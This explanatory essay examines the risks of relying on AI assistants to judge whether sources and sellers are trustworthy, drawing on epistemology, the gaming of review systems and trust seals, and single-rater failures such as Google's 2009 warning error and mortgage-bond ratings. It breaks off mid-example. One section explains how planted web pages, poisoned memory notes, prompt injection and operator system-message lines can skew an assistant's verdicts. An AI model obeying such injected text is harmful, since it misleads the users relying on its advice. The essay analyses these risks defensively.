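# Risks of Delegating Trust Judgments to AI Assistants

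## What it means to let an assistant decide whom to trust

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude whom to trust. Typical questions are "Is this website reliable?" and "Is this seller safe?" An assistant that answers them acts as an AI advisor, meaning an assistant that someone uses to judge whether to trust a source, a seller, another person or a software agent.

A reader who asks an assistant whether to trust a website is delegating a judgment about what to believe, while a shopper who asks about a seller is delegating a decision about money and card details. The reader relies on the assistant's verdict instead of finding out who runs the site, who funds it and how accurate its earlier stories were. If the verdict is wrong, the reader believes something false or dismisses something true, and may never learn of the mistake. A shopper usually finds out when the assistant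 has wrongly approved a seller, because the parcel never arrives or contains a counterfeit. But if the assistant wrongly warns the shopper against an honest shop, nobody finds out except perhaps the shop.

A trust judgment is a decision about whether to believe a source or to deal with a counterpart. A source is the website, outlet, document or person a claim comes from. A counterpart is the seller, service, agent or person on the other side of a dealing, and judging one means predicting its conduct, such as whether a shop will send the shoes it sold. Checking whether a particular claim is true is a separate task, because a good newspaper sometimes prints a falsehood and a bad one usually gets the football scores right. But people often judge the source because they cannot judge the claim.

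The best figures on how many people ask assistants whom to trust concern news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of respondents used AI chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier. A third of those users, or roughly one respondent in thirty, said they ask a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. This ranks high among uses in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low, and in Hungary and Romania, where fewer people trust the news. People in these places may want an outside judge because they distrust the local ones.

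The figures for sellers are less reliable. OpenAI's company newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* (September 2025) reports that "scam checks" account for about 15 million ChatGPT messages a month and that 36% of US adults have used AI to help spot a scam. Surveys about shopping in general contradict one another. Sataua's *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (2026) reports a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping, while EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) cites a figure from the company Impact of 69% who did plan to.

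### Believing what one cannot check

Philosophers worked on the underlying problem long before chatbots. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) begins with things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding. Somebody else has the evidence, but he could not collect it for all his beliefs because "intellect is too small and life too short". He calls this condition epistemic dependence: holding a belief on another person's word without being able to check the grounds oneself.

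Hardwig describes belief on authority using two people, A and B. A has evidence for a proposition p, while B has none but has good reason to think that A does. Hardwig argues that B's belief in p is rational even if B cannot repeat A's inquiry, weigh its results or follow them. In any complex culture, people collectively know far more than one person can check. If belief on authority were irrational, then the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be, which is absurd. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with crude and untested opinions, so it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself.

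That is a strong argument for deferring to somebody, but it doesn't settle whom to defer to. Hardwig concedes that a layperson who asks good questions can spot a few quacks, but only the obvious ones. B can ask a third party, C, whether A is any good, but then B relies on C about A and on A about p. This longer chain may be better, but B still depends on others, and the chain is sound only if someone at the end of it has the evidence.

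Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought laypeople had more to go on than this. He considers a novice who faces two rival experts and has no usable opinion of the subject. The novice lacks the experts' reasons, yet may have reasons to think that one expert's are better than the other's. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for that:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rival's;
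- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by "meta-experts", which include degrees and other credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Arguments are of limited help to novices, who usually cannot tell whether the premises are true. They can notice when one side answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman treats this as a real but fragile indicator, since a well-coached witness can look better informed than an honest one. Novices can more easily find evidence of each side's interests. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.

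His treatment of agreement matters most for AI advisors. Suppose expert X endorses a hypothesis H. The novice should multiply the odds on H by this ratio:

P(X endorses H, if H is true) ÷ P(X endorses H, if H is false)

If a second expert, Y, also endorses H, the novice should multiply the odds again, by the chance that Y joins X when H is true divided by the chance that Y joins X when H is false. If Y blindly follows X, Y joins X whether H is true or false, so this second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. For example, if X is right 80% of the time whether H is true or false, X's endorsement multiplies the odds by 4. Adding a thousand blind followers leaves the multiplier at 4, while adding one independent judge as reliable as X raises it to 16. Even if Y only sometimes agrees with X, Y's agreement adds nothing when Y is as likely to go along with X's errors as with X's truths.

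Goldman says track records may be a novice's best evidence for judging experts, and he explains how a novice can use them. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but on that date anyone there can see whether the prediction was right. Anyone can likewise see whether a mechanic's repair worked. A shopper can check an assistant's verdict on a seller in the same way, at least after buying, but often no later event shows a reader whether its verdict on a news source was right.

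*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that it is hopeless for novices to settle the disputed question themselves, but doubts that they can reliably assess the experts either. Goldman's own conclusion is mixed, and he closes by asking what sort of intermediary might replace blind trust with something better.

### Who rates the rater

An AI advisor could do that job. When a reader asks about an unfamiliar website, it can search for the owner, past corrections, other outlets' opinions and signs of a commercial interest, and summarize the findings in a paragraph within seconds. These checks cover most of Goldman's list, and few readers would have the patience to do them themselves.

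But the user now also has to decide whether to believe the advisor, and Goldman's list is hard to apply to that decision. Smooth, quick argument was already a doubtful sign of credibility in a human witness, and chatbots argue that way on every subject. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, argues that many readers take fluency for truth, especially when the answer appears inside a search engine or email program they already use. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adds that AI systems lack the usual signs of failure, such as hesitation and self-doubt. This is overstated for current chatbots, which do hedge and often show their reasoning. But showing it may not help, because *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that visible reasoning itself encourages users to defer.

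If two assistants draw on the same web pages, the second one's agreement may add less evidence than an independent expert's would, because it may be more like a follower repeating what a guru said. A user could in principle judge an assistant by its track record, but each user sees only a handful of outcomes and so has to trust outside testers to assess it.

Assistants also rely on other raters. Hale (2026), in *This new tool can let you ask Claude*, describes how the security company Norton's scam detector became available inside Claude, so users can ask about a suspicious email or offer without leaving the chat. These users rely on Claude to pass on Norton's judgment of the sender. This may well be an improvement, since Norton specializes in detecting fraud, but it also adds a link to Hardwig's chain.

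### Where a verdict comes from

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a little-known shoe shop is safe to buy from. Four inputs can shape the answer, and different parties influence each one.

Training comes first, long before a user asks about a shop. The developer fits the model to an enormous body of text and then adjusts it, partly with people's ratings of its answers. That text will include some information about a famous shop, but for an obscure one the model has only general patterns, such as what fraudulent shops tend to look like. The developer has the most influence at this stage because it chooses the text and the method, though the people who wrote the text and those who rate answers also have some. Bailey points out that training on human feedback can make a model echo the views a user states, so "this shop is fine, isn't it?" is riskier to ask than "is this shop fine?"

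The assistant may then search the web for pages about the shop and use their text to write its answer. Whoever runs the search decides which pages come up, but anyone who can publish a page may be able to influence the verdict, including the shop, its competitors and a fraudster who has copied its name. Publishing a page is the easiest way for an outsider to do so. In *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, Landymore (2026) reported a test in which three leading chatbots showed shoppers risky stores.

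Many assistants also store notes about the user from earlier conversations, for example that she prefers small shops or has had good experiences with a certain brand. The user influences these notes the most, often without thinking about it. An outsider who gets a sentence into the notes can also affect later answers.

Finally, an assistant's answers can depend on its operator, the company that runs it and can change its instructions, data or ranking. Operators usually give instructions through a system message, a text that the model receives before the conversation and that the user does not normally see. A single line in it could tell the assistant to favor partner shops. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company commits never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and says it intends to optimize answers for the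 user's benefit and not for revenue. Users cannot check whether the company keeps these promises, which also do not cover assistants that other businesses build on its models. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* distinguishes Anthropic from the businesses that build on its models and from the end users. If a shoe retailer runs a shopping assistant on Claude, the retailer is the operator, but Anthropic's training still shapes what the assistant says.

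Developers rank these parties. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's own rules outrank the instructions of the developer who builds on the model, which outrank the user's, and the model by default ignores instructions in untrusted data such as web pages. When that safeguard fails and the model obeys an outside party's text as an instruction, the result is a prompt injection. The safeguard covers only commands, so if a page falsely states that the shoe shop has 40,000 happy customers, the model still has to decide how much weight to give that claim as evidence.

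Much of that evidence comes from reputation systems, which collect reports of past conduct and turn them into a signal that strangers can use. A marketplace does this when it averages buyers' ratings into stars. An AI advisor typically draws on several such systems, so it can detect disagreements between them, but their errors can also end up in its advice.

When many people delegate trust judgments to the same advisor, it can become a single point of failure, a component whose error or capture makes everything that relies on it fail together, like the only power line into a hospital with no generator. Shoppers who judge a seller for themselves make many different mistakes, while those who ask one advisor may all get the same wrong answer. How far an error spreads depends on where it enters. A false note in one user's stored memory misleads that user, a planted web page can mislead anyone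 whose question brings it up, and a flaw in training or in the operator's instructions can reach every user of the product.

### The case for delegating

But people who don't ask an assistant whom to trust seldom do careful research instead. They have little time, and their unaided judgment of strangers is often poor. Americans lost more than $12 billion to scammers in 2024, according to OpenAI's newsletter. Hardwig observes that a layperson who relies on a lesser expert is still better off than one who relies on no expert at all. By that standard, an AI advisor only has to be better than no expert. OpenAI reports in *Scam operations* (2025) that, for every fraud network it described, it had seen ChatGPT help people recognize the scam. It estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. However, OpenAI is describing its own product,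 and it doesn't report how many scams ChatGPT missed.

Lange argues that users should treat an AI advisor's verdict as one strong reason among others. He rejects total deference, a view he calls AI preemptionism. The argument for that view is that if an advisor reliably outperforms you, mixing your own hunches into its verdict will on average make the result worse, so you should replace your reasons with its output. Lange objects that the advisor may have missed something the user knows, and that users who drop their own reasons lose the means to notice when the advisor goes wrong. He proposes that users defer by default but hold back when the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, when there are signs of bias or repeated error, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they have evidence the system probably did not consider.

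A shopper can easily apply the last of these tests. If the advisor has approved a seller and the seller then asks for payment in gift cards, the shopper knows something the advisor did not. The other tests are harder because they bring back the novice's original problem, since the shopper has to know where the advisor is reliable and how it tends to fail.

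## How online reviews and trust seals were gamed

Rating systems supply AI advisors with evidence about sellers, and they are also the closest precedent for the advisors themselves. Online shoppers have relied on short verdicts about strangers since the 1990s, and sellers have had just as long to learn how to influence those verdicts.

### What a reputation system has to do

Buyers on the auction site eBay sent money to sellers they had never met and would probably never deal with again. A seller could keep the money and lose only one customer. eBay addressed this with its Feedback Forum, which let the buyer and seller rate each other +1, 0 or −1 after each sale and add a comment. eBay showed the running total next to each username. Even if a cheated buyer never came back, later buyers would see what she had written.

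A review system has to collect reports from people who gain nothing by writing them, combine the reports into a summary, and show it to customers before they choose. It also has to make good conduct profitable, which happens only if customers act on what they see. When they do, careful sellers can charge more than careless ones. Without this information, buyers offer every seller the price of average goods, so the best sellers leave and the market fills up with bad ones. The economist George Akerlof called this a "market for lemons".

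Reputation systems can fail at every stage. Buyers may not bother to leave a review, or may fear an angry reply. eBay's feedback total ignored price, so fifty honest sales of stickers counted as much as fifty honest sales of cameras. Once a good record brings in money, sellers can also profit by faking one. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) discusses three threats: whitewashing, dishonest or careless feedback, and Sybil attacks. By 2011, theorists had worked out why whitewashing and Sybil attacks are so hard to stop.

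### Starting again under a new name

Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells the story of a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members exposed her, she turned up in a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then in another group.

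In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheaters get nothing. When a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them. Players can look up the full history of any name, but they can also take a new name for free.

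When players must keep the same name, nearly everyone cooperates, because anyone who cheats one partner is punished by the next. If players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer and avoid punishment. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single case of cheating, but then one malicious player or one accidental mistake would end cooperation for everyone. A more robust arrangement is for veterans to cheat newcomers some of the time and for newcomers to tolerate it.

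The required dues follow from a short calculation, if the population is large and mistakes are rare. Cheating a fellow veteran gains 1 point now. Let q be the share of meetings with newcomers in which veterans cheat. A player who returns under a new name then expects to do worse in the next round by q(2 − α), and has a 1 − α chance of still being in the game. The dues therefore deter cheating if

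(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1

If a tenth of the players leave each round, q has to be about 58%. The average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 in this example.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better under these conditions. To deter cheating, a system must make an old name worth more than a new one, and the least wasteful way is to transfer value from newcomers to veterans. Distrusting a seller with no history is therefore rational, even if most new sellers are honest. On eBay, new sellers had to accept lower prices. An AI advisor that warns shoppers about every shop without a track record puts new shops at the same kind of disadvantage.

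An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats keeps poor honest people out. Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary gives each person a single pseudonym for each marketplace or forum, using a cryptographic signature that prevents the intermediary from knowing which pseudonym belongs to whom. People keep their privacy but cannot discard their record without attracting suspicion. The intermediary must be able to tell whether two applicants are the same person.

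### One person with many accounts

In a Sybil attack, someone gains influence over a system by creating many false identities. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether a computer network could prevent this without a central authority. A computer on such a network can check whether two remote identities belong to different machines only by testing them itself or by relying on identities it has already accepted to vouch for them.

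To show that two participants are separate machines, a test has to demand something one machine could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. But an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as a hundred participants. Unless all the tests happen at the same time, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and pass as any number of participants.

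Vouching has similar problems. Suppose the network admits anyone whom ten existing members vouch for. Ten dishonest members can then admit an unlimited number of fake members. If honest members coordinate poorly, even a single weak attacker can show a different identity to each group of ten at a different time. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can get 100 identities accepted. Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible in practice unless a central authority certifies that each identity belongs to a separate party. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, such certification usually requires manual or in-person checks, which can be costly and slow for a large system.

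Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that fake accounts never improve an attacker's rank. Symmetric rules are a large family that use only the pattern of who trusts whom and give no account special standing. A site that uses one therefore cannot rely on it as a substitute for keeping fake accounts out.

A dishonest trader can defeat a symmetric rule by copying the whole network of ratings. Suppose 500 traders rate one another, and he ranks near the bottom. He creates 500 fake accounts and has them rate one another in the same pattern as the real ones. A symmetric rule cannot distinguish the copy from the original, so the fake double of the most respected trader gets the same score as the real one, and the dishonest trader now owns an account at the top of the ranking. He rarely needs to go this far. Loiseau (2016),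 in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which symmetric rules fail even if the attacker can add only one identity.

In *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) consider this standard very strong because it forbids any gain in rank, and they try to limit the damage instead. Their example is PageRank, which scores a web page by how often a surfer would visit it by following random links and sometimes jumping to a random page. A page can often triple or quadruple its score by exchanging links with one other page and linking nowhere else. They propose scoring a page by the probability that the surfer reaches it before the next jump, a probability the page's own links cannot affect. Fake pages can still raise a page's score if the surfer can start from them, but not if the surfer always starts from a fixed set of trusted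 pages.

The theorem does not apply to asymmetric rules of this kind because they measure trust from a particular starting point. Some start from the person asking and measure how much trust can flow from her to a stranger through people she already knows. *Anduin* (2026) adapts this approach to a marketplace of software agents. Such rules work poorly for a shopper who knows nobody connected to the seller. If everyone shares the same trusted starting points, whoever chooses them gains power over all the scores, and a mistake in choosing them affects every user.

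An AI advisor that counts how many websites praise a shoe shop faces the same difficulty, because one person can own all of them.

### What sellers did on the large review sites

eBay's early problem was politeness and fear more than forgery. Resnick and Zeckhauser, in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, studied a large set of eBay sales from 1999. Users left feedback after more than half of the transactions, although they gained nothing by it, and almost all of it was positive. Dupree, writing about Zeckhauser's research in *Harvard Magazine*, gives a figure of 1% negative among buyers' comments. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were also highly correlated, which is what one would expect if people returned praise for praise and blame for blame.

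*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2013) examined reciprocal feedback on eBay, where many sellers waited for the buyer to rate first and a buyer who complained could expect a complaint in return. In laboratory markets, the researchers tested two alternatives: hiding both ratings until each side had submitted one, and adding a rating that only buyers could give. Such changes made ratings more accurate and trade more efficient. eBay introduced separate buyer-only ratings in 2007 and stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback for buyers in 2008.

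Outright forgery is harder to study because a good fake review looks like a real one. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, got around this by comparing two travel sites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked a room through it. They looked at almost 3,000 US hotels to find which ones had TripAdvisor reviews that differed most from their Expedia reviews.

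The differences appeared where owners had the most to gain. Small independent owners keep the full benefit of a fake review, while a large chain risks its whole brand if somebody exposes one. Independent hotels with small owners had relatively more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, and hotels near them had relatively more one-star and two-star reviews. Mayzlin and colleagues estimate that such a hotel had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner, and that its neighbor had about six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no close neighbor. The average hotel had about 120 reviews. These estimates come from patterns across many hotels, so they cannot show that any particular review was fake. But the patterns are hard to explain innocently, because ordinary differences between the two sites' users would not depend on who owned the hotel next door.

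*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) studied the Boston restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of the total. Restaurants had more suspicious five-star reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains had fewer than independents. Restaurants received more suspicious bad reviews when they faced more competition from similar places nearby. Yelp's filter surely catches some honest reviews and misses some false ones, so the 16% is not a measured rate of fraud. But the pattern of incentives matches the one for hotels.

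*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) provides direct evidence from Amazon. The researchers joined private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers, and followed about 1,500 of the products on offer. A reviewer bought the product on Amazon in the normal way and posted a five-star review. The seller then refunded the price through a service such as PayPal, sometimes adding a few dollars. Ratings and sales rose while the sellers were recruiting. After they stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that many buyers felt cheated. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but on average only after more than 100 days, when sellers had already gained most of the benefit.

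### The TRUSTe seal

A website can pay an expert organization to inspect it and then display the organization's seal, instead of relying on average customer ratings. TRUSTe, founded in 1997 as a nonprofit, issued the best-known privacy seal of the early web. A site paid a fee, submitted its privacy policy and practices for review, and could then show visitors the seal. Visitors needed no expertise of their own as long as they trusted TRUSTe.

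Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether sites with a trust seal were more trustworthy than sites without one. He combined a list of TRUSTe's certified sites with SiteAdvisor's ratings of about half a million popular websites. SiteAdvisor's software automatically downloaded programs from sites to check for spyware, and signed up with new email addresses to see how much spam followed. In data from early 2006, it rated 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites, so a visitor who knew these figures should have been more suspicious of a site with the seal.

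Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, the process that fills a market with lemons. A famous retailer gains little from a seal because shoppers already trust it, while a site that plans to install spyware on visitors' computers gains a lot. Such sites fail the inspection or don't apply if the certifier's standards are strict, but if the standards are loose, the sites that most need a seal to win trust are the most eager to buy one. TRUSTe's income came from the sites it certified, so it had a financial reason not to turn customers away. Bond issuers likewise pay for their own credit ratings.

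One objection is that TRUSTe certified privacy policies, and a site could honestly disclose that it would send a lot of email. The seal would then be accurate in a narrow sense but still misleading, since few visitors would read it as a warning to expect spam. Edelman was also an adviser to SiteAdvisor, whose ratings he used to measure trustworthiness. But by the same ratings, sites with a certificate from BBBOnLine, which the Better Business Bureau ran with stricter entry requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average. So seals can work, and the TRUSTe result is not simply due to a bias in SiteAdvisor's ratings against sites with seals.

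In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that TRUSTe had told the public it rechecked every certified site once a year, but had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and early 2013. TRUSTe had also let clients go on describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. It settled for $200,000. The case shows that inspections were weaker than the seal implied, which is the condition under which Edelman's mechanism operates. It doesn't confirm his percentages, because the FTC did not examine whether certified sites were worse than others. In 2017, TRUSTe paid another $100,000 to settle with New York's attorney general, who accused it of inadequate checks on children's websites.

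Dishonest sites could get TRUSTe's seal by applying, paying and passing its review, so they didn't need to hack TRUSTe or forge the seal. Visitors had little chance of noticing, because it is hard to tell which website spyware came from, and anyone who traced it would have learned only about that site, not about the seal in general. Revealing the problem took a dataset covering hundreds of thousands of sites.

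### Proof of purchase, filters and laws

Review sites have mainly responded by making fake identities more expensive. Expedia, for example, lets only customers post, so each fake review costs as much as a hotel room. This deters a competitor who wants to post fifty complaints, but it works less well against sellers who fake reviews of their own products, because they get the money back. The reviewers on Facebook really had bought the products, so Amazon could label their reviews "verified purchases", which made them more convincing.

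Filters look for suspicious timing, wording and links between accounts. Amazon said it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023. That shows effort, but outsiders can't tell how well the filter works without knowing how many fakes got through. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, observes that many systems rely on keeping their algorithms secret, avoiding high-stakes uses or drawing on side information about users, and compares this with the patchwork state of cryptography before it had a mathematical theory. Secrecy hinders fraudsters, but it also leaves an honest restaurant with little way to find out why its good reviews disappeared.

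Governments have added rules and penalties. Since 2022, the European Union has required businesses that display reviews to state whether and how they check that the reviewers are real customers. In the United States, an FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. Each knowing violation could carry a penalty of up to $53,088 in 2025. The rule does not make a platform liable merely for hosting a fake review that somebody else wrote. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations.

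Britain's law goes further on that point. Since April 2025 it has banned fake reviews and required sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. The regulator's earlier investigations led Google, in January 2025, and Amazon, in June 2025, to promise stronger detection of fake reviews and stronger sanctions against businesses that use them to boost their ratings.

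These rules probably deter established companies, which have a reputation and money to lose. They are less of a threat to a seller who operates from abroad and can open a new account next week. A ban works on that seller only if the platform can recognize the same person again, which is the problem described by Friedman and Resnick and by Douceur.

### How useful ratings stayed

Ratings still kept some of their value. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that a seller's record on eBay predicted later performance, although the net score eBay displayed was far from the best predictor they could build from the same data. Nearly all the feedback they studied was positive, which made the rare complaint informative.

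Buyers acted on the records too. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and two colleagues had an established dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new names without a history. Buyers paid about 8% more under the established name. Since the dealer was the same and the lots were matched, the difference comes from the record. Newcomers on eBay had to give up roughly that much, in line with the theory of dues.

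Missing ratings also turned out to be informative. Nosko and Tadelis (2015) reported in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* that the median eBay seller had 100% positive feedback, which made the displayed percentage nearly useless for comparing sellers. They divided positive ratings by all of a seller's transactions, so that buyers who left no rating counted against the seller. Buyers were more likely to return to eBay after dealing with sellers who scored well on this measure. eBay could calculate it because it had a record of every sale, but an advisor that reads only public reviews cannot.

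The evidence that ratings help buyers judge how good a product is is weaker. *Navigating by the Stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared Amazon's average ratings for 1,272 products with test scores from the magazine *Consumer Reports* and found only a weak correlation. Some of that gap may exist because buyers care about things that laboratories do not measure. But shoppers relied heavily on the average even when it came from very few reviews. Star ratings seem to be better at exposing a seller who never sends the parcel, which any buyer can notice, than at showing which of two car seats would better protect a child in a crash.

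## When everyone relies on one rater

A review site collects many small verdicts, so no single reviewer has much influence. In some other systems, one company issues a verdict that millions of people act on. Two such systems failed well before AI assistants existed, one within minutes and the other over several years.

### Google's 2009 warning error

On the morning of 31 January 2009, Google warned people around the world that nearly every website might be harmful. The company kept a list of addresses known to install malicious software and added the words "This site may harm your computer" to any search result on the list. That morning, an update to the list included a lone slash, which Google's system treated as matching every address. Gaither (2009) reported in *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’* that the warning appeared on almost all results from 6:30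 to 7:25 a.m. Pacific time, and that clicking on a result produced an error message.

Google released such updates in stages. According to the company's blog post, reprinted in The Next Web's *Google Broke Because of Human Error!?* (2009), the warnings began appearing between 6:27 and 6:40 and disappearing between 7:10 and 7:25, so each user saw them for about 40 minutes. Releasing an update in stages can contain a mistake only if somebody checks the first stage before starting the next, and the 13 minutes over which the warnings began appearing left little time for that.

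The first version of Google's post said the list came from StopBadware, a nonprofit. According to *The Day Google Broke the Internet* (2009), StopBadware replied that Google generated the list itself, and Google then corrected the post. An ordinary user had no way to find out who had made the judgment.

The mistake was easy to spot because few people can have believed that the whole web had become dangerous overnight. If the stray entry had been the address of one honest shoe shop, probably only the shop would have noticed. A faulty line in an operator's instructions to an AI advisor could affect users just as quickly.

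### Triple-A ratings for mortgage bonds

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bought thousands of home loans at a time, pooled them and sold investors bonds that paid out as the borrowers repaid. They divided each pool into slices. The lowest slices absorbed the first losses, so the top slice lost money only if a great many borrowers defaulted. Investors could hardly inspect the loans themselves, so they relied on grades from the rating agencies Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. The best grade, triple-A, meant a loss was extremely unlikely.

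The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the rating agencies called themselves "an umpire in the market" but did not review individual mortgages or check that the loans were as the sellers described them. They left that to the firms that packaged the loans, which often examined only a sample. In Hardwig's terms, people relied on one another in a long chain, and too few at the end of it had looked at the evidence.

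From 2000 through 2007, Moody's gave its triple-A rating to 42,625 of these mortgage securities, according to the commission's chairman, Angelides (2010). Only six private-sector American companies held that rating while the commission was working. ThinkAdvisor's *Warren Buffett Testifies at FCIC Hearing* (2010) quotes Angelides as saying that Moody's rated $869 billion of mortgage securities triple-A in 2006 and that 83% of them were later downgraded.

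The banks that sold the bonds also paid for the ratings, and a bank that found one agency too strict could go to another. An agency could therefore win business by being slightly more lenient each time, without anyone ordering a false rating. Moody's revenue from rating complex products grew by 523% between 1998 and 2007. According to the US Justice Department, Moody's admitted in a 2017 settlement of nearly $864 million that it had departed from its published methods without telling the public. Having three agencies did little to protect investors from this pressure, because all three competed for the same customers.

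The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission notes that some investors were required to use credit ratings, and that regulators tied capital requirements to them. Some investors therefore could not ignore the ratings even if they doubted them. No comparable rule forces a shopper to follow an AI advisor.

The commission concluded that the crisis could not have happened without the agencies. Ospina and Uhlig (2018) dispute that in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*. Among the more than 143,000 mortgage securities they studied, those rated triple-A had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. That loss was far larger than a triple-A rating implies, but not catastrophic. Their figures leave out collateralized debt obligations, which repackaged the riskier slices into new triple-A bonds and did much worse.

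Both sets of figures can be right, because a downgrade is a revised forecast and many downgraded bonds went on to pay nearly in full. But when thousands of investors rely on the same label, changing it can itself do damage. The commission says the downgrades of 2007 and 2008 "wreaked havoc across markets and firms". How much of the crisis this explains is still disputed, but it is much better established that one small group of raters erred in the same direction for years and that investors around the world relied on them.

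Google's error was an accident. It reached everyone almost at once and benefited nobody, so Google had every reason to fix it. The bond ratings went wrong slowly, because the agencies had an incentive to give paying customers the ratings they wanted, and they profited from it while it lasted. Better file checks and a quick way to undo an update can deal with an accident but not with an incentive, because the system is then working as its owner intends. An owner can also alter verdicts deliberately. This is a concern with Grok, a chatbot that checks facts on the social network X and has the same owner.

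### A thousand shoppers and one advisor

Suppose 1,000 people each have to decide whether to trust a fraudulent seller. If each misjudges the seller 10% of the time, independently of the others, about 100 are fooled, and the number will nearly always be between 80 and 120. Now suppose they all follow one advisor that errs 5% of the time. On average only 50 are fooled, but they are all fooled or spared together. One time in twenty the seller fools all 1,000, and the rest of the time nobody.

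If the only harm is that each victim loses $50, people are better off with the advisor. Someone who meets twenty such fraudsters will be fooled about twice without the advisor and about once with it.

The clustering of errors matters when harm grows faster than the number of victims. A payment company can refund 100 customers out of its ordinary income, but 1,000 claims on the same day may bankrupt it. Clustering also makes errors harder to discover. If 100 out of 1,000 people fall for a fraud, the 900 who saw through it can warn them, but if all 1,000 accept the same wrong verdict, the first warning has to come from a victim.

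Relying on one advisor also concentrates the harm from mistaken distrust on fewer honest sellers. If 10% of shoppers wrongly distrust a good shop, it loses 100 customers out of 1,000 and stays open. If all shoppers follow an advisor that wrongly distrusts 5% of good shops, most good shops do better than before, but one in twenty loses all its customers.

The example so far treats the 5% error rate as fixed, as if errors happened by chance, but a fraudster can try to raise it. A fraudster who gains *g* from each victim can justify spending up to *g* to fool one person, and up to *N* × *g* to fool an advisor with *N* followers. If *g* is $50, the limit is $50 for one shopper, $50,000 for an advisor with 1,000 followers, and $50 million for an advisor with a million. An attack that works only some of the time is worth proportionally less.

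An advisor's error rate on ordinary sellers is therefore a poor predictor of its error rate on sellers who pay to deceive it. In the example, delegation reduces the average number of victims only if the fraudster succeeds less than 10% of the time.

The formula gives an upper limit, and *N* is usually much smaller than the advisor's total number of users because it includes only people who ask about that seller and would act on the answer. Fooling people one at a time can also be cheap, since a fraudster can send the same email to a million people for very little money. A large following also makes defense more worthwhile, because one improvement protects every follower. But the defense may fall short because the operator decides how much to spend on it, while the followers bear the losses.

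### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The obvious worry is a rare failure that harms them all at once, as one disease can destroy the crops of farmers who all plant the same variety of potato. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual goes wrong and the shared algorithm is better than each judge it replaces.

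In their model, firms hire from the same pool of applicants. In a small example, two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, one good and two weak, and the firms choose in random order. Each firm can use its own interviewer or an algorithm that both firms can buy. Each interviewer ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time and otherwise second or third with equal probability. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time.

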